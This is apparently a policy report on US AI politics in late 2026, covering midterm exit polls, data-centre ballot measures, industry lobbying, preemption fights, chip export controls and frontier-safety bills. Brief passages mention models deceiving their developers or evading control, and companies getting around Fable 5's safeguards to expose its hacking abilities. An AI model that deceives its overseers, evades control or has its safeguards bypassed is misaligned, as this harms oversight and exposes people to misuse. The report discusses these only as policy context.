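Until the middle of 2026, AI barely appeared in most polls of voters' priorities. By the elections of 3 November, it clearly mattered to many people. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. The widely quoted 56% is the sum of these two figures.

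This question let voters name as many major factors as they liked. In the CBS News (2026) exit poll, about nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. Hot Air's *What the Exit Polls Say About Why Republicans Lost* (2026) gives a figure of 74% for the war with Iran. When CBS asked voters to pick a single issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. Shortly before the election, Saad (2026) had found in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the war were the leading issues. AI had become one of several important issues, but nobody can tell how many voters were thinking about the technology itself, because the NBC question combined it with data centres.

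Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 House seats to 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the party also gained six governorships, for a total of 30. President Trump can still veto bills, and Democrats are about 30 House seats and 11 Senate seats short of the two-thirds needed to override him.

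Several candidates who campaigned against data centres won despite heavy spending by the AI industry and its allies. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him by 50% to 45.1%, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised to halt data centre construction and defeated Governor Greg Abbott. Abbott had boasted that Texas would be the centre of AI development, then announced a stop to new permits as opposition grew.

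Fewer candidates ran on the dangers of frontier models. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) names three who won:

- Abdul El-Sayed, elected to the Senate from Michigan, wants to ban superintelligence and AI that designs more capable AI.
- William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, opposed local data centres and called for a pause in AI development.
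- Scott Wiener, who won a House seat in California, had written several of that state's AI laws and wants federal safety standards that outsiders verify.

None of this shows that AI decided the election. A president's party usually loses seats in midterms, Trump's approval rating was 38%, and most voters told CBS that inflation had caused their families hardship. CBS News (2026) called the result a referendum on the president. But politicians act on what they think voters will punish, and several Republicans evidently thought voters would punish support for data centres, because they changed their position before the election.

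### Counting the data-centre votes

Voters had a more direct say through local ballots. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) has the most reliable count because it covers final tallies for every measure. There were 41 measures in ten states on 3 November, and voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, a small town in North Dakota, where voters declined to add a review of large industrial projects.

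The figure of 33 that many outlets reported comes from an early tally. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that by early Wednesday one tracker had recorded 33 restrictive measures as passed, with six more likely to pass and five places yet to report. Counts of more than 40 passed measures come from trackers that define a data-centre measure more broadly. "40 passed" is also slightly wrong, because one community limited data centres by refusing to open public land to them. Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, reports that the election reference site Ballotpedia had counted at least 50 measures for the whole of 2026 by 4 November. Of these, 47 had been decided, 46 of them against the industry.

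Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed only five measures in early April. A tenfold rise in seven months is the kind of sudden shift Baumgartner and Jones described. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that over half of the November measures began as citizen initiatives and that 77% of voters across the measures sided against data centres.

### From electricity bills to frontier models

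Most of these voters opposed data centres for reasons other than AI safety. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults in August and asked opponents of data centres to explain why in their own words. Environmental damage came up in 28% of the answers, the effect on daily life in 15%, distrust of AI or the industry in 13%, and utility bills in 10%. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) found similar worries among Ohio voters, who also complained that officials had kept projects secret.

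According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed a data centre in their community, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. A general dislike of AI could therefore make voters receptive to rules on frontier models. It could equally be that people who distrust large companies dislike both AI and data centres, and would be content once those companies paid for their own electricity.

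Legislators can satisfy voters who are angry about electricity bills without regulating frontier models. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes protection for electricity customers, but by early December Democrats had not agreed on what a frontier safety law should contain. Yudkowsky predicted that public panic about AI would concern relatively trivial dangers. The data-centre votes partly fit that prediction, though electricity bills are not trivial to households struggling to pay them. The votes also fit Barnett's expectation that public attention would grow as AI spread, but they included no demand for the tests for deception he had in mind.

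The measures themselves will barely slow frontier development. Many limit only facilities above 25 megawatts, and others are pauses of around 180 days. Projects that already have permits will mostly go ahead, and later ones can move to another state. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed three developments totalling 2.3 gigawatts. Companies expect to open 38 gigawatts of capacity by 2027, about 16 times as much.

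### Is AI becoming a partisan issue?

In 2023, about three-quarters of Democrats and a similar share of Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. By September 2026, the parties differed on a related question, with about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans telling AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. In The Conversation's survey, 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed local data centres.

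Even so, majorities of both parties oppose data centres, and most people in both want AI under human control. Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue. About 4 in 10 Americans trust neither Democrats nor Republicans on AI, and nearly 2 in 10 trust both equally.

Party leaders may widen the gap between Democratic and Republican voters on AI. Trump has made rapid AI development part of his programme, and most Democrats who campaigned against data centres also campaigned against him. Opinion on climate change split in this way. In the late 1990s, Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to say that global warming had begun. A decade later, after the parties' leaders had taken opposite sides, roughly three-quarters of Democrats said so but only about four in ten Republicans. If opinion on AI divides similarly, a safety law might have to wait until one party controls Congress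 and the presidency, and the other party could later repeal it.

So far, Republican voters show that people can support limits on AI without making the issue a priority when they vote. Most of them opposed data centres in the CBS exit poll and still voted for Republican candidates. Congress, however, is not completely split by party on AI. By December, more than two dozen House members had joined a new cross-party caucus on AI safety, and one of its three chairs is a Republican.

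### Opinion outside the United States

People in other countries generally want AI regulated too, but they differ in how much they trust their governments to do it. Axios cites a 2023 study by the consultancy KPMG in which 71% of people across 17 countries thought AI needed regulating. The share of people confident in their government's ability to regulate it ranged from 45% in Britain and 49% in the United States to 70% in India and 86% in China, though people in China may hesitate to criticise their government to a pollster.

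Concern about AI also varies by country. In the median country of a 25-country Pew survey in 2025, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The share was 50% in the United States and Italy but 16% in South Korea. If South Korea's government joined an international agreement to slow AI, it would have to persuade a public much less worried than America's.

AI is the public's main concern in almost no country. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) asked people in 107 countries to name their country's most pressing problem, and the economy, work, governance and safety ranked highest. Yet the EU and China regulated AI without much public pressure, and Australia announced its plans after a breach that did little harm. Officials can act on an issue that most voters rank low if no powerful group resists, so public concern matters most where developers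 and their investors have a lot to lose, as in the United States.

### How far policy follows opinion

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page took 1,779 proposed policy changes from survey questions asked between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether the federal government adopted each one within four years. Once they accounted for the views of affluent Americans and interest groups, the average citizen's views had almost no separate effect. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

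Critics replied that average and affluent Americans mostly want the same things. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of these proposals. When they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the statistical method could miss ordinary citizens' influence because the two groups' views are so similar. These criticisms weaken the claim that only the rich have influence, but they don't challenge the 43% figure. American institutions make it easier to block a change than to pass one, regardless of who wants it.

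Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared 39 policies across the American states in *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012) and found that policy matched majority opinion only about half the time, but more often on issues that attracted more public attention. The public pays attention to data centres but very little to tests for deception in frontier models. Gilens and Page also counted a change as a success for the public if it came up to four years after the poll, which could be too long for AI.

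## Who works for and against binding rules

Few groups in American politics have as much at stake in AI rules as the companies that build frontier models and their investors. They can spend heavily to block or change rules that voters like.

### Why a few companies can outweigh the public

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people who share an interest often fail to act on it. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $2 billion each and be worth $100 to each of 250 million adults. The public would gain $25 billion and the companies would lose $10 billion. But someone who campaigns for the rule spends their own time and money, barely changes the odds of it passing, and would get the $100 benefit anyway if others won. Most people therefore do nothing. Each company would lose $2 billion under the rule, so it has a strong reason to hire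 lobbyists, and it has only four others to coordinate with.

Olson's argument implies that AI companies will be better organised than the public, especially on subjects like model testing that few voters follow. He allowed for an exception when one member of a group cares enough to pay for everyone, and a few rich donors who fear AI have done roughly that.

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation because it can keep competitors out. He found that American states in the 1930s tended to set tighter weight limits on trucks where trucks competed most directly with railways. Economists call this regulatory capture. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that the leading companies will come to support rules they can meet more easily than their rivals can.

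If Olson is right about AI, the likely failure is that no rule passes, whereas if Stigler is right, a rule may pass but protect the leading companies instead of reducing alignment risk.

### Lobbying in Washington

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Their own filings total only $5.79 million for the quarter, and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to different accounting methods. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same three months, more than any other large technology company.

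The newer companies account for most of the growth in lobbying spending. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its to $3.53 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. Google and Microsoft spent roughly $6.5 million and $5 million, about as much as in previous years.

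Anthropic lobbies for some safety rules, so these totals do not measure opposition to regulation. Lobbying is cheap relative to sales. Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on it in the third quarter, less than 0.1% of its $2.4 billion in sales to China in the three months to October.

### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors spent far more on the elections. Much of the money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest pro-industry network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and wants a light federal framework to replace state AI laws. It raised $125 million in its first few months, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Its main donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen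 and Ben Horowitz.

Leading the Future copied a cryptocurrency super PAC's strategy of defeating a prominent critic so that other politicians would keep quiet. It targeted Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law and was running for Congress. The first attacks, in November 2025, helped him. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, noted that Bores had been nowhere near the front of a crowded field until the industry singled him out.

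Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026 after the network spent $8 million against him. But Public First, the main group backing candidates who want stricter rules, spent $15 million to help him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. His defeat is therefore weak evidence that the industry can buy an election. Public First's fundraising arm had raised $80 million, half of it from the AI company Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

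| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | One light federal framework | Stricter oversight |
| Reported midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's success rate is higher mainly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which cites WIRED. In South Carolina, its Republican arm and an allied committee spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, who lost a seat Republicans had expected to keep. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reported that Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group that wants stricter rules, spent more than $1 million on campaigns against Representative Jimmy Gomez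 of California and Aaron Flint of Montana, and both lost.

Meta concentrated on the states. In 2025 it launched the American Technology Excellence Project, partly to counter state AI rules, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025). In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races through several committees.

Even a winning candidate may not vote as a donor hopes. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulation. Its advertisements also did little to persuade voters to support its policy. One for a Texas candidate was only about American technology investment and beating China, with no mention of AI.

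All this was a small part of the technology industry's political spending. The two networks together spent about a quarter as much as Elon Musk, who spent more than $445 million on the election. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election, so 41 senators allied with the industry can block a safety law.

### The fight over state laws

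Preemption occurs when a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress has passed no general AI safety law, so states have written most of the binding American rules for frontier developers. Technology companies say 50 sets of rules would be costly and confusing, especially for small firms. Their trade association, the CCIA, estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would raise tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the association's assumptions.

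President Trump and Republican leaders in the House have tried repeatedly to give the industry what it wants.

| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| November 2025 | House Republicans seek a moratorium in the defence bill | Congress left it out |
| December 2025 | Trump orders lawsuits against state AI laws and threatens some states' broadband funds | State laws stay in force unless a court blocks them |
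| March 2026 | White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No law by early December |
| June 2026 | House draft pairs a three-year freeze on state rules for AI development with compulsory audits | 203 state lawmakers oppose the freeze |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act would bar new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting | Its Democratic sponsor proposes keeping stronger state laws |

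The administration had more success against individual states. In February 2026, it told a leader of Utah's Senate that a Republican bill on frontier AI was "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state senator by 69.5% to 30.5% in a primary. In May, Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on challenges from Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

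In July, the Federal Trade Commission also sought comments on a statement that federal rules could override conflicting state laws like Colorado's. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency has no such power. In *Executive Order On AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations*, a law firm's analysis of Trump's order, Farmer (2026) expected courts to settle such disputes case by case.

Preemption requires a new law, so the obstacles to legislation that normally protect the industry hinder it here. The terms on offer have also become less favourable to it. The 2025 moratorium would have imposed no federal safety duties in return. The June 2026 draft would have required large frontier developers to pay for an independent audit every six months, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion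 Draft* (2026). The November version of the FRONTIER Act would make federal law a minimum that states could exceed.

A single strong federal law could reduce alignment risk more than uneven state laws, but the danger is a weak one that states cannot strengthen as models change. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Fiefia objects to a temporary freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI." In early December, lawmakers had still not agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

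### What the companies ask for

OpenAI has changed its position more than once. In May 2023, Sam Altman suggested that Congress create an agency to license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead, and the company asked the Trump administration for relief from state laws. On 9 September 2026, seven weeks after admitting its role in the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported.

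Three days later, Amodei published his call for a slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside laboratories, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step and Altman promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Employees of AI companies had their own open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together, although he said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

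These appeals may be sincere. Rules would cost the companies money, yet Anthropic has spent tens of millions of dollars helping candidates who want to impose them. Some employees have also opposed their own leaders. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future amid protests from OpenAI staff over the campaign against Bores.

A less flattering reading follows from Stigler's work. A slowdown that applied to everyone would help the current leaders stay ahead, and a national law could free them from stricter state ones. Compliance costs also matter less to a large company. If audits and paperwork cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.1% of revenue at a company earning $20 billion but 4% at one earning $500 million.

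The June draft only partly fits this reading. It applied only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so start-ups would have been exempt, but a company just above that threshold would have carried a heavier burden than OpenAI. The CCIA was also not among the nine organisations that the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor quoted praising the bill.

A rule can draw support for moral and commercial reasons at once. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers quietly welcomed the bans because they themselves sold liquor on Sundays. A company may likewise support a useful rule because it expects to profit, as DuPont did when it switched from opposing to supporting limits on CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

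OpenAI's lobbying for antitrust protection is harder to judge. Competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to slow down, so an exemption could remove an obstacle to coordination. It could also let a few companies restrict supply and raise prices. An exemption limited to safety measures and supervised by a regulator would be easier to defend than a general one, whatever the companies' motives.

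### The race with China

Opponents of regulation have different interests. Investors want returns, chipmakers want customers, libertarians distrust regulators, and Trump sees AI as driving the stock market. They can all argue that any rule that slows American companies helps China. This argument turns a dispute about one industry's costs into a question of national security, and it appeals to politicians who would not otherwise defend technology companies.

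The race argument may persuade voters less than it persuades politicians. In The Irish Times' *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?*, a Financial Times columnist suspected that many people do not know what the race's finish line is supposed to be, or have heard only technology executives describe it.

The argument about competition with China is strongest against rules that would greatly slow American laboratories but not Chinese ones. It is much weaker against a duty to report incidents, which takes little time, and it does not apply to limits that both countries accept. It also gives the government a reason to control companies whose business helps China, and members of both parties made that case against Nvidia in 2026.

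### How Nvidia won and lost

In late 2025, Congress was considering the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it, with White House support, and negotiators dropped it from the annual defence bill. Senator Jim Banks, who wrote the act, says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

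Within weeks, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, so the government stood to earn money from sales it was supposed to police. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had cultivated a close relationship with Trump. He later told senators that he had donated $25 million towards a White House ballroom and attended a $1 million dinner at Trump's Florida club, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nobody has shown that the donation led to the decision.

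Many in Congress already wanted tighter controls. In January 2026, a House committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block some chip sales to China (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The bill then stalled for most of the year.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company and major Nvidia customer, came under suspicion of smuggling chips to China. Nvidia has said it found no evidence that the chips were diverted.

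Republicans who had deferred to Trump on chips now turned against Nvidia. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the company had "endangered America's lead in the AI race" (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026). The Senate hearing on 3 December was called "Protecting America's AI Advantage" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

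Shortly before the hearing, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to put three chip bills in the defence bill, according to Eastland's unnamed sources. The bills would block sales of Nvidia's better chips to China for at least 18 months, require exported chips to be trackable, and restrict sales of chipmaking machines. Congress had not yet voted, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. That same week, Nvidia announced that some overseas customers would have to use its tracking software.

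The scandal gave a nearly finished proposal the political support it had lacked, as Kingdon's model would predict. Lobbying still shaped the details. Chip equipment makers avoided an outright ban on servicing machines already in China and would instead need permission. Nvidia's critics also face an objection, since keeping the company out of China could give its Chinese rival Huawei a protected market.

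None of the three bills would require American AI labs to test their models for dangerous goals. A safety law would have to win a majority despite opposition from several companies, and without a spy scandal to build support.

### What could shift the balance

Falling profits would leave AI companies with less to spend, but lobbying costs them so little that most could keep it up. A slump could also make governments more protective of the industry. Trump's adviser David Sacks warned in November 2025 that a reversal in AI investment could bring on a recession. But senators of both parties attacked Nvidia's chief executive even though the company had lost more than $1.3 trillion in market value in about a month, according to WHDH's *Senators batter Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in bipartisan hearing*.

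Insurers could make developers safer without waiting for a regulator, by refusing to cover companies that skip tests. But the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from corporate policies. Exclusions make AI more expensive for cautious businesses but don't give insurers influence over developers. A law requiring developers to carry insurance would give insurers that influence. The business group Leadership Now Project has called for AI liability rules, which could increase demand for cover. Insurers would still have trouble pricing a catastrophe that has never happened and that could bankrupt them.

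Other industries have mixed interests. Publishers object when developers use their work, and any company can be the victim of a hack like the one on Hugging Face. But most businesses are customers who want better and cheaper AI, so they have more reason to support liability and incident reporting than to support a limit on new models.

Unions have shown that a small group of workers can stop automation. Leicht notes in *The AI Takeoff Political Economy* that American dockworkers kept machines out of ports despite the economic gains from automation and competition from automated ports abroad. He expects the office workers threatened by AI to be richer, more numerous and more visible, but they are harder to organise, since only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union. Unions also mostly bargain over how employers use technology. The dockworkers' contract protects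 jobs at the ports without limiting what engineers can invent, and a similar deal for programmers would not restrict the training of frontier models.

Employees of AI laboratories are better placed to influence frontier development, because the laboratories compete fiercely to hire them and they see problems before outsiders do. Brockman's cancelled donation suggests they can put pressure on their leaders over political spending. They will lose some of that power if AI takes over more of their research.

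## How long governments take to make AI law, and how much time there is

A rule that survives lobbying still takes time, because legislators have to write and pass it, companies usually get a grace period, and someone then has to enforce it. Several AI laws have gone through most of these steps, so we can compare how long they took with how fast AI is advancing.

### From proposal to enforcement

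| Rule | Proposed | Enacted | First duties | Penalties possible | Covers loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025 | August 2026 | Yes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 (originally August 2026) | December 2027 | No |
| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed, September 2024 | None | None | Yes |
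| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | January 2027 | Yes |
| China, generative AI services | April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2023 | August 2023 | No |

China took four months to go from a draft to binding duties. California took 12 months with SB 53, New York will have taken 22, and the EU took 51 for general-purpose models. These figures count from the first draft, but a response lag starts at the first clear sign of danger. If that sign was the extinction warning that leading scientists signed in May 2023, the first duties covering loss of control came 26 months later in the EU and 31 months later in California.

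The EU was slow partly because the technology changed while it was writing the law. The European Commission's 2021 proposal regulated particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models. The strictest duties in that chapter apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a cutoff known as a compute threshold.

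In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules further, and the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay affects duties on hiring, credit and similar uses, but not the duties on the most powerful general-purpose models, which matter more for alignment.

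California took two bills and almost two years to pass an AI safety law, and the result was much weaker than the first bill. That bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to keep the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Its successor, SB 53, mostly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

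China's internet regulator can issue rules without waiting for the legislature, which explains much of its speed. But the 2023 rules cover the content AI services provide to the public, including whether it is politically acceptable, and they exempt research that a company does not offer to the public. A laboratory could therefore build a dangerous model for its own use without breaking these rules. China's later rules on human-like chatbots, in force since July 2026, took about seven months to make and concern users' wellbeing.

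### What the rules on loss of control require

The EU has the most demanding law. Developers of the most powerful models must test them and reduce any "systemic risk", and the official code of practice lists loss of control as one of four such risks they must assess. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. Under California's SB 53, a model evading its developer's control is a catastrophic risk if this could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. New York's law is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

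The American laws require little that leading companies were not already doing. Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality* that the required safety plans resemble the ones companies had been publishing voluntarily. Such a law stops a company from quietly abandoning its plan but does not strengthen a weak one.

Most other countries have done less. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and 19 countries that have no frontier developer. Only 22% of the provisions it found were in binding law. Outside the EU, none required developers to evaluate their models. Bans were nearly four times as likely to concern an AI system's use as its capabilities, so regulators would usually have to wait for harm before they could act.

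The EU's law will reduce alignment risk only if it changes how American and Chinese companies build their models. Schwab and colleagues describe two views on this. On the first, a company can sell the same model everywhere and prepare extra paperwork for Europe, so the law is cheap to satisfy and has limited influence. On the second, the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and building a separate version for each market would cost too much, so companies that sign the code will follow it worldwide. The second view is more plausible for safeguards built in during training than for documents. On either view, the law would do little about a model that a company never released in Europe.

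### The federal position in December 2026

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI safety. President Trump has instead used an executive order and a voluntary accord. He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown security flaws in common software. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), as the order is titled, invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to hack.

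The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and that one version would have made the review mandatory. By 3 August the administration had finished the details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but it did not disclose them. Two months is fast for a government, but the test would miss a model that was good at deceiving its developers and poor at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as a shift from AI safety, including alignment with human values, to security concerns such as cyberattacks.

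The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, comes closer to addressing alignment. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, companies promised to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models during training and after release, and to keep the models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. An internal team, an outside auditor and a committee of the company's board would each check that the controls work. The accord also says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

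Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed Trump's "super intelligence" accord, which nobody can enforce in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

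In July 2023, seven companies, including Microsoft, made safety promises to President Biden. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* said that the administration would also pursue bipartisan legislation, but more than three years later Congress had not passed any.

Several bills would go much further than the accord:

| Bill | Main provision |
|---|---|
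| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Developers must put advanced models through a federal evaluation programme before deploying them |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Audits and incident reports, plus a power to suspend a model's development or use |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development, with a threshold of 10^25 operations |

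The Hawley-Blumenthal bill of September 2025 deals directly with loss of control. Winter and Bullock wrote in April 2026 that people treated it as a "messaging bill", one that legislators introduce to make a point rather than to pass. They wrote this before the attack on Hugging Face, but the bill still had not passed by December.

The FRONTIER Act has the broadest support of the three. Crowell & Moring counted 11 co-sponsors from both parties in November. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order against a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", even if the company was only using it internally. That power is important because of how much AI now contributes inside laboratories, but the Secretary would first need to find out about the model. Lau and colleagues report that a rewrite by Representative Lori Trahan would add audits of recursive self-improvement,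 in which AI helps build better AI with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building a model and get approval before releasing it. The bill also bans systems with certain warning traits, such as the ability to deceive humans or modify themselves. Crowell & Moring says the bill's definition of superintelligence includes accelerating AI research and entering secured systems without permission. Existing models have arguably done both, so whether the definition covers them would depend largely on how many of the criteria a system had to meet.

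All three bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless they pass in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. That session's main AI business is chip exports. If the bills lapse, supporters will have to reintroduce them, and Trump can veto them until January 2029. Democrats also have to decide who will write the law. Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take power from their own committees.

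### The suspension of Fable 5

While Congress was deadlocked, an order from one department led Anthropic to take two new frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market in an evening. The order arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June and required Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using the models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer.

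The Commerce Department issued the order under its existing export powers, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Ten days earlier, Trump's executive order had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

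The two sides disagreed about the danger. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that exposed Mythos 5's full hacking abilities. Anthropic said the demonstration it had seen showed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find.

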